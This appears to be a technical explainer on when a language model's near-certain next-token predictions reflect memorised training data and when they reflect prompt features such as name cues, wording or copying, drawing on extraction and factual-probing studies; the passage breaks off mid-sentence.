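# Near-certain next-token predictions in language models: telling memorisation from prompt artefacts

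## What a near-certain prediction is and how common it is

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. To write text, the model picks one token, appends it and computes the probabilities again. Often several tokens have a real chance of coming next. For example, hundreds of words could follow "She opened the door and saw a". Sometimes one token gets nearly all the probability, and this is called a near-certain prediction. The threshold is a convention. A top probability of 0.95 is a reasonable minimum, though some researchers use 0.99 or higher.

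Near-certain predictions attract attention because they look like evidence of memorisation. Suppose an auditor gives a model the opening of a newspaper article (the prefix) and finds that it assigns a probability of 0.99 to each next word of the original (the suffix). One possible explanation is memorisation, which means that the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) store information about that particular text or fact and raise its probability above what general predictability explains. General predictability is how probable the same words would be for a capable model that never saw the article. Another possible explanation is a prompt artefact, which means that the prediction is driven by a feature of the prompt other than the information the auditor means to ask about, such as a cue word, a repeated string or a token cut in half.

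### From scores to probabilities

For each token in the vocabulary the network computes a score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user sets; at T = 1 the formula gives the model's unmodified distribution. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) points out that with just two tokens, softmax reduces to the sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the gap between their logits. At T = 1, the odds of the leading token are then exp(gap). A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, so the leading token needs a gap of ln 99, about 4.6.

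The top token needs a larger lead when it has more than one rival. If 50,000 other tokens all have the same logit, the top token must lead each of them by about 15.4 to reach 99% probability, because exp(gap) must equal 99 × 50,000. Real distributions tend to fall between the one-rival case and this one, with a few serious competitors and many tokens of negligible probability.

Temperature divides every gap between logits. With only two candidate tokens, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the leading token's probability from 0.99 to 0.91. Lowering T to 0.2 raises a token at 0.70 to 0.986, so a low temperature can turn an ordinary preference into a near-certain prediction. Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, has a similar effect. With k = 2, a token at 0.60 whose runner-up has 0.02 rises to 0.97. The probability at T = 1, before any truncation,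 is therefore the informative one for working out where a prediction comes from.

The probability of a whole suffix is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. Fifty tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.61 (0.99⁵⁰), and at 0.95 each they give about 0.08. For a 50-token suffix to reach 0.95, its tokens must average about 0.999. A long suffix that stays near-certain throughout is therefore a much stronger finding than one near-certain token, though it does not necessarily mean the model has memorised the text.

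Researchers often report entropy in place of the top probability. It measures how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 nats when 50,000 tokens share it equally. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a link between entropy and top probability. For a given top probability, entropy is lowest when one other token has all the remaining probability. That minimum is 0.056 nats for a top probability of 0.99, so any distribution with entropy below 0.056 nats must have a top probability above 0.99. But a distribution with a top probability of 0.99 can have higher entropy, such as about 0.16 nats when the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens. Counts that rely on an entropy cut-off will therefore, if anything, miss some near-certain predictions.

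### The base rate

Near-certain tokens are common in the settings where researchers have counted them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, work through problems from the American competition AIME at T = 1, and recorded the entropy of its prediction for each of more than a million reasoning tokens. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of them, which corresponds to a top probability of about 0.9987 or more if only one other token has any probability. Only a fifth of the tokens had entropy above 0.672.

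Wang and colleagues list word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions among the most predictable tokens. Once a model has written the first half of a long word, it is rarely uncertain about the second half. Fu and colleagues give the same example for the probabilities near 1 in their data. The least predictable tokens include words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where an argument can change direction.

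Ko and colleagues counted near-certain tokens in seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, on solutions to 230 mathematical problems each. They repeated the count at several cut-offs:

| Top probability above | Entropy cut-off (nats) | Qwen3-8B | Range over seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 78.4% | 75.5–86.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.199 | 75.2% | 71.9–83.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 69.1% | 64.3–77.6% |
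| 0.999 | 0.008 | 61.9% | 52.0–70.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, the strictest row applies a slightly harder test than Wang and colleagues did, yet the share is higher, 61.9% against 50.6%. Ko and colleagues switched off the model's extended "thinking" mode, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and mixed easier school problems with the competition ones, and any of these could explain the gap. The base rate therefore depends on more than the model, and it may be quite different for news prose, dialogue or poetry.

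A near-certain prediction is weak evidence of memorisation if such predictions are also common in unmemorised text. Suppose 69% of tokens in unmemorised text have a probability above 0.99. Finding one such token would then multiply the odds of memorisation by only 1/0.69, or about 1.4, even if every memorised token were near-certain. An auditor who reports that "most tokens" in a passage had a probability above 0.99 may therefore be describing ordinary text.

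All of these counts come from tuned models. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, in which the network learns only to predict text, mostly text that people wrote. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), or by rewarding outputs that a person or an automatic checker approves (reinforcement learning). The result is a tuned model, the kind behind most chatbots. In a base model, a probability of 0.99 is roughly an estimate of how often similar text continues with that token. A tuned model's probabilities can't be read this way, because the later training favours some responses over others regardless of how often people write them. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that instruction tuning lowers entropy but makes models fit human text less well.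 *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) found that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma4's choice of opening word was far more concentrated after tuning than before.

### One answer every time

People also mistake repeated output for near-certainty. Many users run models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and amounts to a temperature of zero. It returns one answer however flat the distribution is. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. In an ideal computation, greedy decoding picks "eggs" on every run, so someone who tried the prompt a hundred times would not learn that "butter" was almost as probable.

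On real hardware, the order of two nearly tied tokens may even reverse between runs. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on what else they are computing, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. Fu and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times while varying what else was being computed, and compared the probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed, even though the logits varied by similar amounts throughout. This is because the slope of softmax at probability p is p(1 − p). Changing a logit by 0.1 shifts a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but shifts one of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Near-certain predictions are therefore easy to reproduce, which helps with measuring them but doesn't show what caused them.

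One needs the probabilities themselves to see how far ahead the leading token is. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, obtained them through the OpenAI and DeepSeek APIs, which returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. These are enough to recognise a near-certain prediction but give only an approximate entropy. If a provider offers no probabilities, one can sample repeatedly at T = 1 instead, though this is slow. It takes 59 identical answers in a row to rule out, with 95% confidence, a top probability below 0.95, and 299 to rule out one below 0.99.

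### Certain, calibrated, correct

A high probability may also be poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so nine in ten of the answers to which it gives 0.9 should be right. Games of chance make miscalibration easy to see because the correct distribution is known in advance. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, and both gave "heads" a probability of about 1.0 instead of 0.5. Asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" an average probability of 0.96, and still 0.924 when the prompt specified a fair die. DeepSeek-Chat drew a playing card with an average probability of 0.6, which rose to 0.994, instead of falling, when the prompt asked for a random draw. All these answers were valid outcomes, but the models gave them far too much probability.

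Near-certain answers to factual questions can be false. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added a short preamble in the voice of a child with a school project, and some of the answers became wrong. For the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, about a fifth of these wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of 0.9 or above. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these errors, because the model had repeatedly answered the same questions correctly without the preamble. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies errors on two separate axes, knowledge and certainty.

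Ko and colleagues found the same thing in chains of reasoning. They looked for tokens after which the chance of reaching the correct final answer fell sharply, estimating that chance from 64 new continuations at each position. Qwen3-8B had given 47.9% of these damaging tokens a probability above 0.99, compared with 9% for Llama-3.2-1B. Near-certain tokens make up a smaller share of damaging tokens than of all tokens, but when one is damaging, sampling again at the same position will almost never avoid it.

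### Memory or prompt?

In the same experiment, Ko and colleagues gave the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the exact prefixes that preceded Qwen3-8B's 46 near-certain damaging tokens. It favoured the same token in 44 cases, which they interpret as a bias common to the model family. The bias might come from training data that the two models share, or from how both respond to the wording of the solution so far. A probability of 0.999 is consistent with either explanation, so finding a prediction's origin is a separate problem from measuring its probability.

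No closer look at the number would settle it, because every prediction depends on both weights and prompt. Without training the logits would be noise, and without a prompt there would be nothing to continue. Asking whether 0.99 came from memory *or* from the prompt is a little like asking whether the area of a field comes from its length or its width. What one can ask is which change would remove the certainty. Let D be the training data, θ(D) the weights that result from it, x the prefix and y the predicted token. Two comparisons are then available:

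effect of the data = ln p(y | x; θ(D)) − ln p(y | x; θ(D′))

effect of the prompt = ln p(y | x; θ(D)) − ln p(y | x′; θ(D))

D′ is the training data without the suspected text, and x′ is the prefix with one feature altered. If the probability of y falls from 0.99 to 0.98, the effect is 0.01; if it falls to 0.01, the effect is 4.6. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents these as versions of a single problem, in which input features or training items are scored for one output. A third version scores the network's internal components, which shows where a computation happens but does not by itself explain why training produced it.

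D′ and x′ must be chosen so that only the suspected cause changes. Replacing the entire prefix with an unrelated one, or deleting all English from the training data, would remove almost any near-certain prediction, so neither change identifies the cause. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after "The capital of France is". Swapping "France" for "Poland" should change the answer, since the question is about the country. If "Paris" stayed near-certain after a neutral placeholder replaced "France", the rest of the wording would be producing the answer on its own.

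It is well established that prompts can shift such probabilities while the weights stay fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested this with prompts that contradict a stored fact, for instance by stating a false capital before asking for the capital. Expanding the false statement into a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19, though by only 0.01 in one model.

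The main candidate explanations differ in the change that would undo them:

- In the case of memorised text, the weights store a particular passage that the prefix begins, and training without that passage and its near-copies would remove the certainty.
- With a recalled fact, the weights hold an association that many texts support, so deleting one text does little, while changing the subject of the question changes the answer.
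- A cue in a name or in the wording suggests the answer without any stored fact, as when a surname hints at a nationality, and a neutral name or a rephrased question would take the hint away.
- Copying occurs when the token, or the pattern it completes, already stands in the prompt, and removing the earlier occurrence would end it.
- Token boundaries and templates matter when the prefix breaks off inside a word or ends in formatting that one token nearly always follows, so that moving the cut or changing the format would open the choice again.
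- Fine-tuning can fix a habitual opening or answer, in which case the base model would spread its probability more widely on the same prompt.
- General predictability covers the cases where grammar, arithmetic or the syntax of code leaves one sensible continuation, and removing any single training text would make almost no difference.

A token can be near-certain for more than one reason. For example, a model may have memorised a software licence word for word, but if the licence repeats its own clauses, by the third paragraph the model could also produce the next line by copying from the prompt. A model trained without the licence would then still predict that line with near-certainty, even though the original model had memorised it.

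## Memorised passages and merely predictable ones

At each position in the training data, a language model gives some probability p to the token that comes next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, −ln p. The slope of this loss with respect to the token's logit is p − 1, so a token at 0.2 gets an upward push 80 times as strong as one at 0.99. The push shrinks as p rises but never disappears, so if the same token always follows a prefix, enough repetitions can bring p arbitrarily close to 1. If "north" follows half the time and "south" the other half, the pushes cancel and each word settles near 0.5.

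Repetition can make a continuation near-certain even when nothing else favours it. This is hard to observe in ordinary text, because a model also gives the right word a higher probability as it gets better at English.

### Learning a random string

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, separated memorisation from predictability by training models on strings of random letters, which a model can neither have seen before nor work out. They drew strings of up to 1,024 letters from alphabets of 2, 4, 7, 13 or 26 letters and showed each string to a model 100 times. The models included several from the Pythia family, which is popular in this research because its training text, the Pile, is public.

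Pythia-1B learned the string in two phases. In roughly the first eight passes, it learned which letters the string contained and how often each appeared. With a 26-letter alphabet, it guessed the next letter correctly about once in 26 tries, and the entropy of its predictions rose to the maximum, ln 26 or about 3.3 nats. In later passes it learned which letter came at each position, and entropy fell towards zero. Llama2-13B skipped the first phase because it could infer the letter frequencies from about 100 letters of the string.

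Letter frequencies alone can produce high probabilities. In one variant, the researchers kept all 26 letters but made "a" so common that the string had only as much entropy as a series of fair coin flips. This takes about 89% "a"s, so a model that has learned only the frequencies gives "a" a probability of about 0.89 at every position. With 96% "a"s, its predictions would pass the 0.95 threshold without any memorisation of the letters' order.

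Strings that were easy to guess took longer to memorise. Pythia-1B memorised strings drawn from 13 or 26 letters within 100 passes, but not those drawn from 2 or 4. One possible reason is that a few letters identify a position better when the alphabet is large. In a 1,024-letter string of "a"s and "b"s, any given run of four letters turns up about 64 times, whereas with 26 letters it would rarely recur. This can't be the full explanation, because Speicher and colleagues also built strings in which short runs were more predictive, and models memorised those no faster.

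Once a model had memorised a string, it needed only a short part of it as a prompt. After 30 passes over a string drawn from a 26-letter alphabet, the model could nearly always recall the next letter from the preceding 50 to 100, even when random letters replaced everything earlier. Filling the earlier part with one repeated letter lowered accuracy, so the general character of the text mattered too. Recall also faded as the model memorised other strings. Embedding the random strings in Wikipedia text slowed memorisation, but the two phases remained. In natural text, though, the model guesses much better during the first phase, and the boundary between guessing and memory is harder to find.

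### Verbatim extraction

The usual test for memorised passages is verbatim extraction. A researcher splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix and generates the rest with greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

Greedy extraction doesn't require near-certainty. A 50-token suffix would pass if each token were the model's first choice with a probability of 0.6, though sampling at T = 1 would produce the whole suffix less than once in 100 billion tries. Greedy extraction can also miss text that the model reproduces quite often. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a suffix in which 49 of the 50 tokens were Pythia-12B's first choice and the 37th was its second. Greedy decoding chose a different token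 there and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the whole suffix with a probability of 0.162.

They therefore define extraction by probability. If p_z is the probability of producing the suffix in one attempt, the chance of producing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To make that chance at least p, one needs

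n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

With p_z = 0.162, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of producing the passage exactly at least once. Nobody has to run these attempts to find p_z, because the model computes all the token probabilities that make it up in one pass over the full text. Exact matching leaves out slight variations. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B completed exactly with a probability of 0.1431. Adding two almost identical continuations raised the total to 0.3579.

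Any fixed threshold, greedy or probabilistic, classifies some easily predicted text as memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a separate threshold for each string, equal to the best loss a model could reach on it by learning the language alone. However, finding this loss requires training a model without the string.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

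Sorting extracted passages by how a model could have produced them takes less compute. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) does this for every sequence in the Pile that a Pythia model continued correctly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prefix.

*Recitation* covers sequences with more than five copies in the training data. One example, with 175 copies, is a Bible verse listing who will not inherit the kingdom of God. Other examples are software licences and standard website text.

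*Reconstruction* covers sequences that have few copies in the data and follow a simple pattern, either repeating or counting upwards. One such sequence, the numbers from 181 to 202, has two copies, but a model could continue it without having seen either.

*Recollection* covers the remaining memorised passages. They have no obvious pattern and little repetition, so they look like the clearest cases of memory. One example, with two copies in the training data, describes Revava, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank.

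The three kinds differ in how well perplexity predicts memorisation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It is 1 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives each a probability of one half. Among rare sequences, those that Pythia-12B reproduced had clearly lower perplexity than those it did not. The difference was greatest for sequences with six copies and almost vanished for heavily duplicated text.

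This is probably because heavy repetition lowers the loss on a passage whether or not the model can reproduce it exactly. For example, a licence may exist in two versions that differ by one word. A model may give 31 tokens of a 32-token suffix a probability of 0.99 and the differing word 0.3, for a perplexity of 1.05. If it also gave that word 0.99, the perplexity would be only slightly lower, at 1.01. But at 0.3, greedy decoding may choose the word from the other version, and the passage then counts as unmemorised. Rare text has not been repeated enough to lower its loss in this way, so low perplexity on it suggests that the model has memorised the passage or that the text follows a predictable pattern.

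Prashanth and colleagues found that, except in reconstruction, sequences with unpredictable (high-perplexity) prefixes were more likely to be memorised. An unusual prefix may occur with only one continuation and so identify it. A near-certain suffix is therefore better evidence of memorisation after an unusual prefix than after a common one.

Larger models reproduced more sequences of every kind, but recollection grew the most. Between the 70-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, the number of recollected sequences rose more than thirteenfold, from 18,468 to 249,733. Recitation grew about fourfold and reconstruction less than twofold, which suggests that small models already handle simple patterns well. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that the sequences larger models memorise are typically rarer.

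Recollection may not be a separate phenomenon. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained small image-recognition networks to identify a sequence's category from its attention weights alone. These weights record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. If two categories involve different processes, the networks should be able to tell them apart. When the categories were recitation, reconstruction, recollection and unmemorised text, the worst-recognised one had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 64.7%. In the best alternative scheme, the lowest score was 89.0%. That scheme had three categories: unmemorised text, "guess", where the prefix constrains about half the suffix or more, and "recall" for the rest. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but this explains only part of the gap.

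Dentan and colleagues suspect that many recollected passages have near-copies that an exact count misses, or follow templates more complex than repeating and counting. Some of the published examples support this, such as a passage from the Gospel of Luke that has four exact copies in the Pile but probably appears there in many other translations. The study examines only attention in Pythia models, so it can't exclude a difference elsewhere in the network. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a low copy count proves a model memorised something after one or two exposures.

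### Tracing near-certain passages to the training data

All of this work starts from known training text and tests whether a model reproduces it. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, instead started from the near-certain output of Pythia-6.9B and looked for it in the training data. They chose four specialised topics and took a random quotation of 20 to 40 tokens from each of 40 Wikipedia articles per topic. The model continued each of these 160 quotations five times, which gives the 800 prompts they report. They sampled each token at a temperature of 0.7 from the 20 most likely candidates, or from fewer if those reached a combined probability of 0.8.

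In the output they marked every run of six or more tokens that each had a probability of at least 0.9, and divided the runs into overlapping six-token windows. They then counted each window's exact occurrences in the Pile. Of 4,701 windows, 1,909 (41%) had at least one match, and 21% repeated the prompt. By number of matches, the researchers sorted the windows into four categories, with boundaries they describe as arbitrary:

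| Topic | Windows | Repeat the prompt | Synthetic coherence (no match) | Memorisation (1–4) | Segmental replication (5–49) | Frequently encountered text (50 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1,336 | 32% | 62% | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| Drugs | 988 | 7.9% | 33% | 7.5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| Genetics | 1,337 | 29% | 64% | 7.7% | 11% | 17% |
| Nuclear physics | 1,040 | 15% | 75% | 8.1% | 9.3% | 8% |

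In three of the four topics, most windows did not appear in the Pile. One such window was "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", an ordinary phrase for a cryptography text. Drugs were the exception, probably because the Pile contains a lot of biomedical literature, which repeats the same long drug names.

The category called memorisation includes "alcohol, sugar, water, and", a phrase that a model could easily produce without having stored any particular text. Much of what the model has memorised would also fall into the higher-count categories, since more than 80% of the sequences that Prashanth and colleagues found Pythia reproducing had at least six copies. About a fifth of the windows had between 1 and 49 matches, and a count that low is useful mainly because a person can read all the matching documents.

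Windows that repeat the prompt inflate the match rate, as Wuhrmann and colleagues acknowledge. The quotations came from the Pile, so a window has a match there even if the model only copied it from the prompt. If all the repeating windows are among the matched ones, only about 20% of windows matched for some other reason (6% for cryptography and 59% for drugs).

The 4,701 windows must also come from only about 600 runs, since the runs averaged 12 to 14 tokens and a run of 13 yields eight overlapping windows. A few long runs could therefore shift a topic's percentages noticeably.

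### Weighing the matches

The 0.9 threshold is looser than it appears, because the researchers applied it after dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.7. If the token has a single rival, a probability of 0.9 after scaling means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9^0.7, or about 4.7 to 1, at T = 1. The unscaled probability is then 0.82, and it falls to 0.70 if the token has ten equal rivals. Against one rival, a token needs 0.985 after scaling to reach 0.95 unscaled. Many of the windows may therefore fall short of near-certainty as this report uses the term.

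The number of windows that qualify depends heavily on temperature and model size. For genetics, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number from 1,337 to 8,787, while the share with a match stayed between 31% and 36%. At 0.7, the 70-million-parameter Pythia produced 8,528 windows, over six times as many as the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 34% of them had a match. Yet the small model reproduced only a quarter as many training sequences in the counts by Prashanth and colleagues, so more high-probability text did not mean more memorised text. Small models and low temperatures both tend to produce repetitive text, which may explain much of the increase in windows.

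The search may have missed some matches, so the true match rate may be above 41%. Its index stored the Pile as Llama 2 tokens, but Pythia uses a different tokenizer, which can split the same words at different points.

It's also unclear what rate to expect, since the study has no comparison with windows of lower probability. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile with Pythia's tokens and checked it for matches with text that Pythia-12B wrote without a prompt. With ordinary sampling, 7% of the model's ten-token sequences occurred in the Pile, compared with 2% for human text written after the Pile was collected. At a temperature of 0.5, the model's share rose to 29%. A low temperature alone therefore produces many more matches, but these figures don't give a baseline for six-token windows, which match more easily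 than longer ones.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots with better controls. They searched 10 terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters from the models' answers, excluding any overlap with the prompt. Matching strings made up about 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. They then asked for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training cutoff. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The excess is good evidence of memorisation, but the overlap for later events arose even though the models could not have read any reports of them.

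An exact match between a model's answer and its training data shows that the words were available in training, but not that they caused the prediction. *OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool that searches the full training data for such matches within seconds, offers them as places where the model "may have learned" a phrase. One possible test for an effect is to change a word and see whether the probability falls. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared sentences from the training data with copies that differed by one word and did not appear in it. The originals had a lower loss in at least 92% of pairs, by a median of about 0.4 nats per token. Either memorisation or fluency would explain this. Jane Austen wrote "quite a week" rather than "rather a week", and a model that knows English well would prefer her version even if it had never read the book. Comparable unseen text is a fairer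 baseline. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54% of ten-token Wikipedia suffixes from its training data and 1.84% of similar ones from outside it.

The absence of a match is equally hard to interpret. A model may learn an idea from dozens of paraphrases and then express it in new words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that even when parts of a translation, a poem or an argument have matches, those matches don't explain how the model combined its sources. Exact search can also miss a source that the output follows closely. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens,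 the new names broke the text into short fragments that many unrelated files shared, and the true source no longer came first in the results.

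## Factual answers: recall, name cues and wording

A fact has no fixed wording, so searching the training data for matching text rarely shows where a factual answer came from. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in". A model that answers "Sweden" is correct and may have stored that fact. But the name also looks Swedish, and a model that relied on this cue would give the same answer for a Lindgren who never appeared in its training data. The wording alone can also favour an answer. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is.

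Changing the subject helps to tell these apart. Suppose "Sweden" has a probability of at least 0.95 after the original prompt, and that only one cause is at work:

| Prompt | Stored fact | Name cue | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Astrid Lindgren was born in" | near-certain | near-certain | near-certain |
| The same, with an invented Swedish name | less certain | near-certain | near-certain |
| "She was born in" | less certain | less certain | near-certain |

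Causes often combine. For example, "Sweden" might have a probability of 0.02 after "She was born in", 0.80 after an invented Swedish name and 0.99 after Lindgren's. The name cue then adds 3.7 to the log probability, and the stored fact adds only 0.2 because a probability of 0.80 can't rise much further. In log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the name cue adds 5.3 and the fact adds 3.2. Log odds are the better scale for near-certain predictions because they have no upper limit.

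### The prompt-only prediction

The last row of the table is a prompt-only prediction, the model's answer when a neutral placeholder replaces the subject. To obtain it, one records the probabilities of the possible answers with the full prompt, then replaces only the subject and records the probabilities at the same position. If the answer keeps nearly all its probability, the wording is enough to produce it. If the probability falls sharply, the answer depends on the subject, but this doesn't show whether the model used a stored fact or only how the name looks.

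Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, used this method on BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They blanked out the subject as well as the answer, which left prompts like "___ was born in ___". The questions covered 41 relations, such as place of birth and native language. In LAMA, the standard set of such questions, a few answers are correct for many of the questions, so they built a second set, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often.

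A model that recalled the facts would spread its answers evenly over WIKI-UNI, where the five most common correct answers per relation covered less than 8% of the questions. BERT's five most frequent answers per relation covered 52%. Its accuracy was 30% on LAMA but 16% on WIKI-UNI. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between the prompt-only distribution and the distribution of full predictions exceeded 0.6. These correlations describe whole relations, so they don't show how many individual answers came from the wording.

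Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured prompt bias (a preference for certain answers that comes from the wording, whatever the subject) by comparing the prompt-only distribution with a uniform one:

bias = JS(P(y | T), U)

T is the prompt without its subject, y is a possible answer, and U is the distribution that gives every answer the same probability. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For "___ is affiliated with the ___ religion", BERT gave "Christian" a probability of up to 90% with no subject. Xu and colleagues counted only answers of the right type, in this case religions, so the probability of "Christian" over the whole vocabulary may have been lower.

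A uniform distribution is a questionable ideal. More people come from London than from a small village, so a model with no other information should favour London. Prompt bias causes errors when it outweighs the information about the subject. For example, when asked about the religion of Albanians, BERT still answered "Christian". When Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector produced by the prompt-only run from the corresponding vector BERT uses to compute its answer, the answer changed to "Muslim", which their benchmark counts as correct.

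Across all questions with handwritten prompts, this correction raised accuracy on WIKI-UNI from 20.0% to 24.2% and lowered it on LAMA from 37.1% to 32.4%. The drop on LAMA is consistent with bias having produced some of the correct answers there. Bias can't have produced most of them, because always giving the answer that the wording alone made most likely scored only 5.2% on LAMA.

The BERT results are now mainly of historical interest. The newest model Xu and colleagues tested was Llama 2 7B, from 2023. The correction affected it similarly, raising its score by 4.4 points on WIKI-UNI and lowering it by 3.5 on LAMA. Its accuracy on LAMA was 51.9%, much higher than BERT's, so the subject probably had more influence on its answers.

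Models that continue a text need a different placeholder from BERT's blank. Saynova and colleagues use "He", "She" or "It". *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) repeats a letter such as "x" or "W" until the placeholder has as many tokens as the original subject, which keeps later words at the same positions. No placeholder is completely neutral. "She was born in" is normal English but indicates that the subject is female, while a row of x's is unlike most text. An answer that stays near-certain with several placeholders is therefore better evidence of prompt bias than an answer that does so with only one.

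### Prompts that learn the answers

Small changes of wording can raise accuracy without making the prompt match the question any better. Cao and colleagues compared two prompts for a person's citizenship. "X is Y citizen" produced no correct answers, while "X returned to Y" was correct 44% of the time. For the place where someone worked, "X was born in Y" scored 40% and "X used to work in Y" scored 11%. In both cases, the answers predicted from the prompt alone were distributed more like the correct answers for the higher-scoring prompt.

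The problem gets worse when a computer searches for the prompt, adjusting it until the model answers more of a set of example questions correctly. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed one such method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts the vectors that stand for the prompt's words instead of choosing real words. It raised BERT's accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%. The example questions were about different subjects from the test questions, so the gain looked like better access to stored facts.

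But the examples contain information that carries over to new subjects. Always giving the most common answer for a relation scored 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%, for instance by learning that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. Neither method uses a language model. To ask what position a person held, an earlier search method, AutoPrompt, put the string "explorers voting municipal → consecrated" after the person's name. With this prompt, BERT answered "bishop" for every person in the test.

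As a control, Zhong and colleagues optimised prompts for a network with BERT's design but random weights, which can't contain any facts. OptiPrompt still got some answers right, so those answers must have come from the optimised prompts. AutoPrompt got none right, but it got some right when only the word vectors were random in an otherwise intact BERT.

They then divided LAMA into 10,546 easy questions, which simple classifiers or randomly initialised models could answer after training on the examples, and 23,493 hard ones. OptiPrompt scored 34 points higher than handwritten prompts on the easy questions and 9 points higher on the hard ones. The 9-point gain may reflect real recall, although other patterns in the examples could also have contributed. Even on a hard question, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both answered that Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in Antarctica, which is the most common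 answer to the continent questions.

Zhong and colleagues say they can't determine from their analysis which strategy produced a particular answer. The controls can still help an auditor who has tuned a prompt until a model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.99. If the same tuning works on a network with random weights, that probability is not evidence that the original model stored the fact.

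### What a name gives away

A personal name is often a good clue to where someone comes from, but some names are better clues than others. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) gives the examples of "-ovich", a Slavic ending found in several countries, and "Lee", which is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries. A model's predictions could reasonably be more certain for some unfamiliar people than for others.

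Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, made the strength of the clue adjustable. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute linked to it. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random from all K possible values. An unknown person with a given surname therefore has the linked attribute with probability

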